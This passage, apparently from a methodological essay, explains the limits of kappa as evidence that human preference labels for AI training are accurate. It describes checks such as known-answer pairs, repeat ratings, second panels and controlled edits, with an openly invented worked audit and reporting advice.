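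Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove a more general point about lost information. They distinguish the one answer that a rater gives under a forced choice from the full set of answers that the rater considers reasonable. Consider two populations judging the same pair:

| Opinion | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
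| Only A is a reasonable choice | 80% | 0% |
| Only B is a reasonable choice | 20% | 0% |
| Either is a reasonable choice | 0% | 100% |
| Choose A when forced | 80% | 80% |

In the second population, 80% choose A for some minor reason, such as its length. The votes are split as in the first population, so the pair again contributes 0.36 to kappa. If everyone had chosen the shorter response, the pair would have contributed the maximum of 1, even though nobody thought B was a bad choice.

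Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices can recover these opinions unless the task is "fully specified", meaning that raters have an option for every set of answers they might consider reasonable. With A and B, there are three possible opinions but only two buttons. A third button would be enough if raters are told to press it whenever both choices are reasonable. An ordinary tie button may not do this, because some raters will press it only when they think the responses are exactly equal.

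The main experiments in that study concern AI judges, not preference labels. Across 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that checking judges against forced human answers could lead a developer to pick a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one the researchers' method selected. The example about toxic comments had only forced human answers, and the theorem implies that these can't show how often people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers had to assume that rate, and the best judge changed with the assumption.

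Some raters can't rank the responses because the responses are good in different ways. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. The person may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equal, because a small improvement to one wouldn't make them prefer it. A rater comparing a frank response with a comforting one can be in the same position, but a forced choice records a preference anyway.

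### Is it a preference about the right thing?

Raters can also have a firm preference about something other than what the developer meant to ask about. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Asking raters the same question twice won't expose the problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent answers.

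Kappa exposes a misreading of the labeling criterion only if raters on the panel read it differently from one another, because they will then sometimes choose different responses. Suppose a developer wants emotionally supportive responses, but a rater could read the criterion as asking for informative ones. The more supportive response is also the more informative one in 70% of pairs, and the two readings favor different responses in the other 30%. Assume also that raters apply their own reading without mistakes.

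| Raters' reading of "helpful" | Kappa | Labels that match the developer's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All read it as "informative" | 1.00 | 70% |
| Half "informative", half "supportive" | 0.70 | 85% |
| All read it as "supportive" | 1.00 | 100% |

The mixed panel has the lowest kappa, but its labels are closer to what the developer wanted than those of the panel that unanimously misread the word. If the developer responded to the kappa of 0.70 by training everyone to look for information, kappa would rise to 1 and the labels would get worse.

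Clear guidelines can help, and a high kappa often shows that raters followed them. But raters can follow the same guideline and still miss the concept if the guideline describes it badly. This is hard to detect from a vote, because preference is what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a "thin" concept, one that records that one thing is better than another but not why. Helpfulness and honesty are "thick" concepts, which combine a description with an evaluation. To judge whether a response is helpful, for instance, you have to work out what the user was trying to do and whether the response would help them do it.

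On their account, people first evaluate the options by several such concepts, then weigh the results against each other, and then choose. A label records only the choice. Two raters who both pick the frank response may have given honesty different weights, and might disagree on the next pair, where honesty requires giving up more kindness.

### Should the developer want what the raters prefer?

Imagine a user whose father died of a heart attack last week. The father had mentioned chest pain in the morning, but the user didn't call an ambulance until the evening. The user asks whether their father would have lived if they had called earlier.

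Response A says that an earlier call would have made no difference. Response B says that early treatment improves the chance of survival, that nobody can know whether it would have saved him, and that many people mistake this kind of pain for something minor. All five raters know that A's claim is false, but they choose A because it is kinder, and they would make the same choice if asked again the next day.

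All five raters agree on this pair, and a dataset of similar pairs, with A and B assigned by coin toss, would have a kappa of 1. Whether the label is right depends on what the developer asked. If the question was which reply the rater would rather receive, the label is correct. If it was which reply is more honest, all five raters were wrong. If it was which reply is better for the user, people will disagree about whether the label is right. Reply A comforts the grieving user, who may later learn the truth, or may wait too long to get help when another relative has chest pain. Kappa is the same in all three cases because the votes are the same.

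This differs from the flattery experiments, where raters may have missed a mistake. Here they know the facts and their preference is real, so neither more votes nor better fact-checking would change the label. This leaves open whether a model should be built to satisfy such preferences.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several things an AI system could aim to follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Preferences have practical advantages. A system can observe what people choose, but nobody can directly observe what is good for them. Economists have long studied preferences, and a system that tracks them is less likely to do things nobody wants.

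There is also a moral argument for relying on preferences, because doing so respects people's own judgement. A developer who overrules five people's choice of a kind reply is claiming to know better than they do what bereaved people need. Developers can be wrong about this, and they have commercial interests.

That argument is strongest when people choose for themselves. The five raters were choosing for a stranger, and the user might have wanted the truth. Gabriel also doubts that preferences have much authority in general, for three reasons. People prefer things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how other people should live, and some of these are malicious. And people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve.

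Gabriel was writing about preferences that people reveal through their behaviour, so not all of the reasons apply to labels. Addiction, for example, is unlikely to explain why a rater prefers one response to another. But a rater could easily prefer a response that scolds a user for their private life, and if most raters share that attitude, the label will be reliable.

One possible fix is to count only the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This would correct for many raters who choose a falsehood because they believe it. It would not help with the heart attack pair, where the raters already know the facts. Gabriel makes the same point, drawing on David Hume, who held that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a harmful one.

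Gabriel therefore favors values, understood as what the system morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society". Later writers have mostly accepted the criticism of preferences but disagree about what should replace them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining them as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people which criteria they used in actual choices. The five raters might answer that they chose based on kindness to someone in grief. The developer would then know that they had put kindness ahead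 of honesty, which the votes alone could not show.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should not be the target of AI alignment at all. They think a system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. In their view, RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters who follow a developer's instructions give evidence about a standard rather than about their own wishes.

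If that is right, the five votes for the comforting falsehood are only evidence about what a good assistant would say, and an agreed standard of honesty could outweigh them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give another case, in which most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. A developer can add up their answers to learn what people would enjoy, but not to decide whether the model should generate the stories. Likewise, if most raters don't notice a demeaning stereotype, a model trained on the majority's harm labels will probably repeat it.

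The weak point of this view is that somebody must choose the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant, which means asking people for their judgements again. They also accept that learning from preferences is adequate for limited tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as planning a trip or checking mathematics homework. For these tasks, the two sides would often train the same model. The two sides disagree on pairs like the one about the heart attack, where an agreed preference conflicts with a standard the developer has promised to uphold.

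### When a low kappa is the right result

If people hold different values, accurate labels will differ. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the privileges that the state grants to Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups. In the survey, 49% wanted to keep the privileges and 48% wanted equal treatment regardless of race or religion. A representative panel choosing between two equally well-written responses, one defending each position, would probably split almost evenly. The pair would then add almost nothing to kappa, even though every label could be a sincere and stable report of what the rater thinks.

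A low kappa can't confirm that this is the reason, because guessing and weak preferences also produce disagreement. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of votes go to the response that takes a particular side, and that side is labelled A as often as B. Kappa is then 0.16. This could happen because 70% of people firmly hold that view and 30% firmly reject it, in which case they would all repeat their choices if asked again. It could also happen because each person wavers and picks that side 70% of the time, in which case they would repeat only 58% of their choices.

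Developers may use differences in values to excuse poor data. Such differences can explain why raters disagree about ethnic privileges, but not why they disagree about whether a program reverses the words in a line of text. For pairs that do involve values, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend different treatments for different causes. If raters have no opinion, the developer should drop their answers or give them less weight. If they interpret "helpful" differently, the developer should clarify the instructions. If they hold different values, the developer should keep the disagreement and use methods that can represent it.

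Ordinary reward models represent disagreement poorly. When people divide evenly over two responses, the Bradley–Terry model fits their votes best by giving both responses the same score, as it would if everyone were indifferent. A language model trained on those scores cannot learn to tell a pair that hardly matters to anyone from a pair where either response would anger half the population.

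## Which further checks test what kappa cannot?

A developer needs evidence beyond the original votes to find out whether labels are accurate, stable over time or shared by other groups. To organise the search for this evidence, Harvey and colleagues treat labelling as a measurement with four stages: defining a concept, turning the definition into a task, having people do the task, and testing the results. Kappa covers only part of the last stage.

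Their account draws on 132 publications and on interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most of the interviewees who ran such projects tried to reach high agreement. Several doubted that high agreement meant the labels were correct, but felt that outsiders wouldn't accept the data without it.

### Where bad labels come from

Harvey and colleagues trace problems with labels to five sources. The examples in the table apply them to preference labels.

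| Source | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the rater doesn't follow the instructions | A tired rater picks the neater answer without checking the facts | Retrain the rater or give feedback |
| Ambiguity: the instructions don't settle the choice | One answer is right but breaks the user's word limit, and the other is wrong but keeps to it | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility: the pair lacks necessary information | The prompt asks about an attached contract that the rater can't see | Supply the contract or drop the pair |
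| Subjectivity: the choice depends on the rater's values or taste | Both responses are good jokes for a wedding speech | Clarify the instructions |
| Identity: the wrong kind of rater gives the label | A rater pastes the pair into a chatbot and submits its choice | Remove the rater |

Clearer instructions are a suitable remedy for subjectivity when the developer has a standard in mind. If the developer wants the labels to record people's own taste in jokes, clearer instructions could remove that taste from the labels.

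Low agreement alone doesn't show why raters disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated disagreement as error and refused to pay the raters, which can't help if the contract is still missing. Individual votes sometimes help identify the cause. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, five experts rated whether an AI assistant had done what its role required. One expert judged that 1 of 30 outputs fell short, and another judged that 13 did. The developers attribute this gap to different readings of the rating instructions, which would make ambiguity the cause.

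### Kinds of validity

Harvey and colleagues also describe several kinds of validity. A developer checks face validity by reading some labels and judging whether they look right. Eight of the ten interviewees did this, but people rarely write down or publish the results. A task has content validity if it covers the whole concept. If the instructions for "helpful" mention only factual accuracy, they leave out whether the user could follow the answer.

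Testing convergent validity means comparing the labels with another sound measure of a related concept. For example, raters who compare programs should mostly prefer the ones that pass their tests. Labels with predictive validity predict a relevant outcome, such as whether the chosen response solves the user's problem. A model can predict a bias accurately, so building an accurate model from the labels doesn't show that they are valid, though some interviewees thought it did.

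Discriminant validity is poor when labels follow something that shouldn't matter. A developer could train a simple model using only the length of each response, and measure how often it correctly predicts the rater's choice. High accuracy would be a warning sign of bias, but not proof.

### Pairs with known answers

A developer can hide pairs in which one response is known to be better among the ordinary pairs, and count how often raters choose that response. This can expose mistakes that raters share, which kappa counts as agreement.

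*PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on long videos, includes such a check. Three people judged each of 152 pairs of answers, in which the developers had deliberately made one answer worse. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.781, which would imply an accuracy of about 94% for a single rater if mistakes were independent. Individual raters actually chose the intended answer 93.0% of the time, and the majority chose it on 147 pairs.

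Agreement was a good guide to accuracy here, but the raters had help from an interface that highlighted the differences between the answers and showed video clips selected by an AI model. The same model had helped to check the answer key, so one mistake could have caused the same error in both the raters' labels and the key.

People did much worse in a test reported in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had an AI model write two long factual responses to each of 100 prompts, then inserted one to three errors by hand into one response in each pair. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one response gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight. On average, three non-experts called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the more accurate response in 76.83% of the rest, or about 63% of all their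 judgements.

Known-answer pairs need to be about as hard as the ordinary ones. Raters for *Play Favorites* passed more than 97% of attention checks, which were responses written to deserve low ratings. That is good evidence that they were paying attention, but not that they could judge between responses of similar quality. Interviewees told Harvey and colleagues that an unrepresentative answer key will keep missing the same problems.

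### Asking the same rater again

Asking a rater the same question more than once shows whether their choice is stable, but researchers seldom do this. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." In *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported such a check.

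In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, although you would expect weak preferences to be less stable. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +37 points.

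Abercrombie and colleagues propose reading the two kinds of agreement together:

| | Raters disagree with each other | Raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own choices | Different but stable views | Clear item and good labels |
| Raters change their own choices | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor labelling | Systematic errors, or values that changed between sessions |

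The bottom-right cell should be nearly empty, because independent raters can't agree with each other more than with themselves unless conditions change. If they seem to, they may have copied from one another the first time, or something may have changed before they repeated the task.

The evidence for the rest of the grid is weak. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, in tasks such as spotting offensive language. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched each other 66.7% of the time. Both figures are probably lower than usual, because the researchers chose texts that had divided earlier raters. Two experts then classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these classes didn't explain the levels of agreement. The experts also often disagreed about the classes, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47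 on the four tasks. The grid is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but it isn't enough on its own to establish why people disagree about a pair.

The two responses should swap sides for the repeat, because otherwise a rater who always picks the left one will look perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two responses were, reversed the order and also included some identical responses to test attention. Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies that varied the delay before the repeat, and in both, consistency fell as the delay grew. A stable bias, such as always preferring the longer response, won't show up at any delay.

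### A second panel

A second panel, recruited separately and given only the written instructions, can show whether the labels depend on who gave them, as they did for the summaries in *SummEval*. But the comparison can be misleading if each panel gives only a few votes.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the labels that two crowdworkers and two screened experts gave each pair in MultiPref. On 2,885 of the 10,461 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Either group alone would have seemed completely reliable on these pairs, yet the two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of them and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

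Jha attributes the reversals to the choice of panel, but chance could produce as many. If 80% of crowdworkers and 80% of experts prefer the same response, the two groups have identical tastes. Yet when two crowdworkers agree with each other and two experts agree with each other, the two pairs will still choose opposite winners 11% of the time. To separate the two explanations, a developer needs to compare agreement between the panels with agreement within each one.

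The consequences also depend on how the developer uses the labels. The six AI models in MultiPref ranked in the same order under both panels' labels, because many of the reversals cancelled out. Jha estimates that a change of panel would change at least one model's rank 28% of the time in a ranking of six models, and 86% of the time in a ranking of ten.

Recruiting a second panel can reveal a taste peculiar to the first, which splitting the first panel in half cannot. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests where people prefer advertisements in chatbot responses, reports reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 between random halves of its data. The overall preferences are therefore stable, but a taste shared by the whole panel would appear in both halves. Two separate panels can also share a mistake, and when they differ, the votes don't show which panel is right.

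### Controlled edits

A controlled edit changes only one property of a response. A developer can add sentences that repeat the response's content to test length, state the same claims more confidently to test tone, or change a date or a name to test correctness. Raters then choose between the original and the edited version.

A preference for longer responses may be a sensible preference for complete ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two in a test of AI judges by comparing each response with a padded version and a shortened one. A judge that favors length alone will choose the padded version over the original, and the original over the shortened one. A judge that judges by content will also reject the shortened version but won't favor the padded one. Claude came closest to this second pattern, preferring the complete response 96% of the time and leaning slightly against padding.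 The same test would work with people.

The edits themselves need checking, because an AI model that lengthens a response may also drop a fact or muddle an argument. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals to look for such damage. Even edits without this damage can reveal only the biases that the developer thought to test.

### A worked audit

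A hypothetical dataset has 10,000 pairs, each with three forced-choice labels, and a kappa of 0.8. Three quarters of the prompts are factual or technical, and the rest involve value judgments. All the results below are invented.

| Check | Invented result | What the developer would change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 factual pairs with known answers, one label each | 90 right | Have experts recheck factual pairs that the longer response won |
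| 200 pairs repeated after two weeks, with sides swapped | Same response in 184 | Nothing |
| 100 responses paired with padded versions | Padded version chosen in 70 | Tell raters to ignore repetition, then test them on new edits |
| 300 pairs labelled by a second panel of three | Cross-kappa of 0.78 on factual prompts and 0.06 on values | Keep both panels' votes on values instead of one majority label |

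The 95% interval for 90 correct labels out of 100 is about 83% to 94%. If mistakes were independent, a kappa of 0.8 would imply an accuracy of 95%, which is at the edge of that interval, so the total alone is weak evidence of shared mistakes. The developer learns more from where the ten mistakes are. Suppose eight of them are among the 25 pairs in which the wrong response is longer. Accuracy is then 68% on those pairs and 97% on the other 75. The padding test also suggests that raters favor longer responses, because they chose the padded version 70% of the time (with an interval of 60% to 78%) although the padding added nothing.

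A kappa of 0.8 between independent raters implies that they should repeat at least 90% of their choices when they see the same comparisons again. These raters repeated 92%, which gives no cause for concern. If they had repeated only 75%, the developer should have asked whether the raters had worked alone and whether somebody had removed dissenting votes before calculating kappa.

Of these checks, the second panel would make the most difference. Raters from different panels match 89% of the time on factual prompts but only 53% on prompts about values, barely more than chance. If raters within each panel agree well on the values prompts, the original labels record one group's values, and a developer shouldn't train on them as though everyone shared those values.

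### Cost, and questions without answers

This audit needs 1,300 extra labels, about 4% of the original 30,000. They would cost about $1,500 at five minutes a label and $14 an hour, the rate *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid. The second panel accounts for more than two thirds of that, so a small project might start with the other checks. Difficult material costs more. *PlaylistEval* needed 87 hours of labelling at an average of $8.23 an hour, or about $4.70 for each of its 152 pairs. Somebody also has to write the known-answer pairs and the edits, and halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many pairs.

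Rushing raters is a bad way to save money. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement.

Known-answer pairs cover only questions that have correct answers, and many preference labels concern taste or values. In the worked audit, the 90 correct labels are therefore no evidence about the quarter of the dataset that concerns values. A developer can extend the method to some of these labels by using pairs that the written instructions settle. For example, if the instructions put honesty first, raters should prefer an unwelcome truth to a comforting lie. Such pairs test whether raters follow the instructions, but not whether the instructions are good. Where the instructions don't settle a choice, such as one between two poems, the developer has to rely on repeated questions and a second panel.

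Even simple factual questions can lack a clear answer. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* gives the example of whether a photograph of a Lego figure holding a Lego guitar contains a guitar. If experts can't agree, the definition of a guitar may be at fault, and the picture doesn't belong in an answer key. Several people should therefore answer the test questions independently before the developer uses those questions to grade anyone.

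### What to report beside kappa

Most of what a reader needs in order to interpret a kappa costs the developer nothing extra to collect.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often two raters matched, and how many pairs were unanimous |
| Interval | The 95% interval, and whether it allows for a change of pairs, raters or both |
| Label coding | Whether "A" means a screen position or a system, and how the calculation treats ties |
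| Pair selection | Where the responses came from, and whether the developer favored easy or close pairs |
| Panel | How many raters took part, who they were, and how the developer recruited, trained and paid them |
| Independence | Whether raters could discuss pairs, see other votes or use AI tools |
| Filtering | Which votes, pairs and raters the developer removed, with kappa before and after |

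*PairPref* (2026) shows why raw agreement is useful alongside kappa. Two people checked 200 pairs of situations for a test of how AI models use stored preferences. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. A reader who saw only the kappa might think the check had failed.

The treatment of ties can matter nearly as much. For Casu and colleagues, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. Alpha was 0.47 with ties included, while Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68 where both raters picked a side. (Recording votes by model name probably raised both figures.)

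Some kappa values are meaningless unless the paper reports how its items were filtered. *BenchPreS* (2026), another test of how AI models use stored preferences, states openly that it kept only the items on which all three raters agreed. Kappa calculated from the published items would be exactly 1, however often the raters had disagreed about the items that were removed.

Developers should also publish the individual votes, with an anonymous code for each rater, so that others can recalculate kappa and compare groups. Jha tried to compare panels in HelpSteer2 as well but couldn't because the published data combined the scores and didn't record who gave them.
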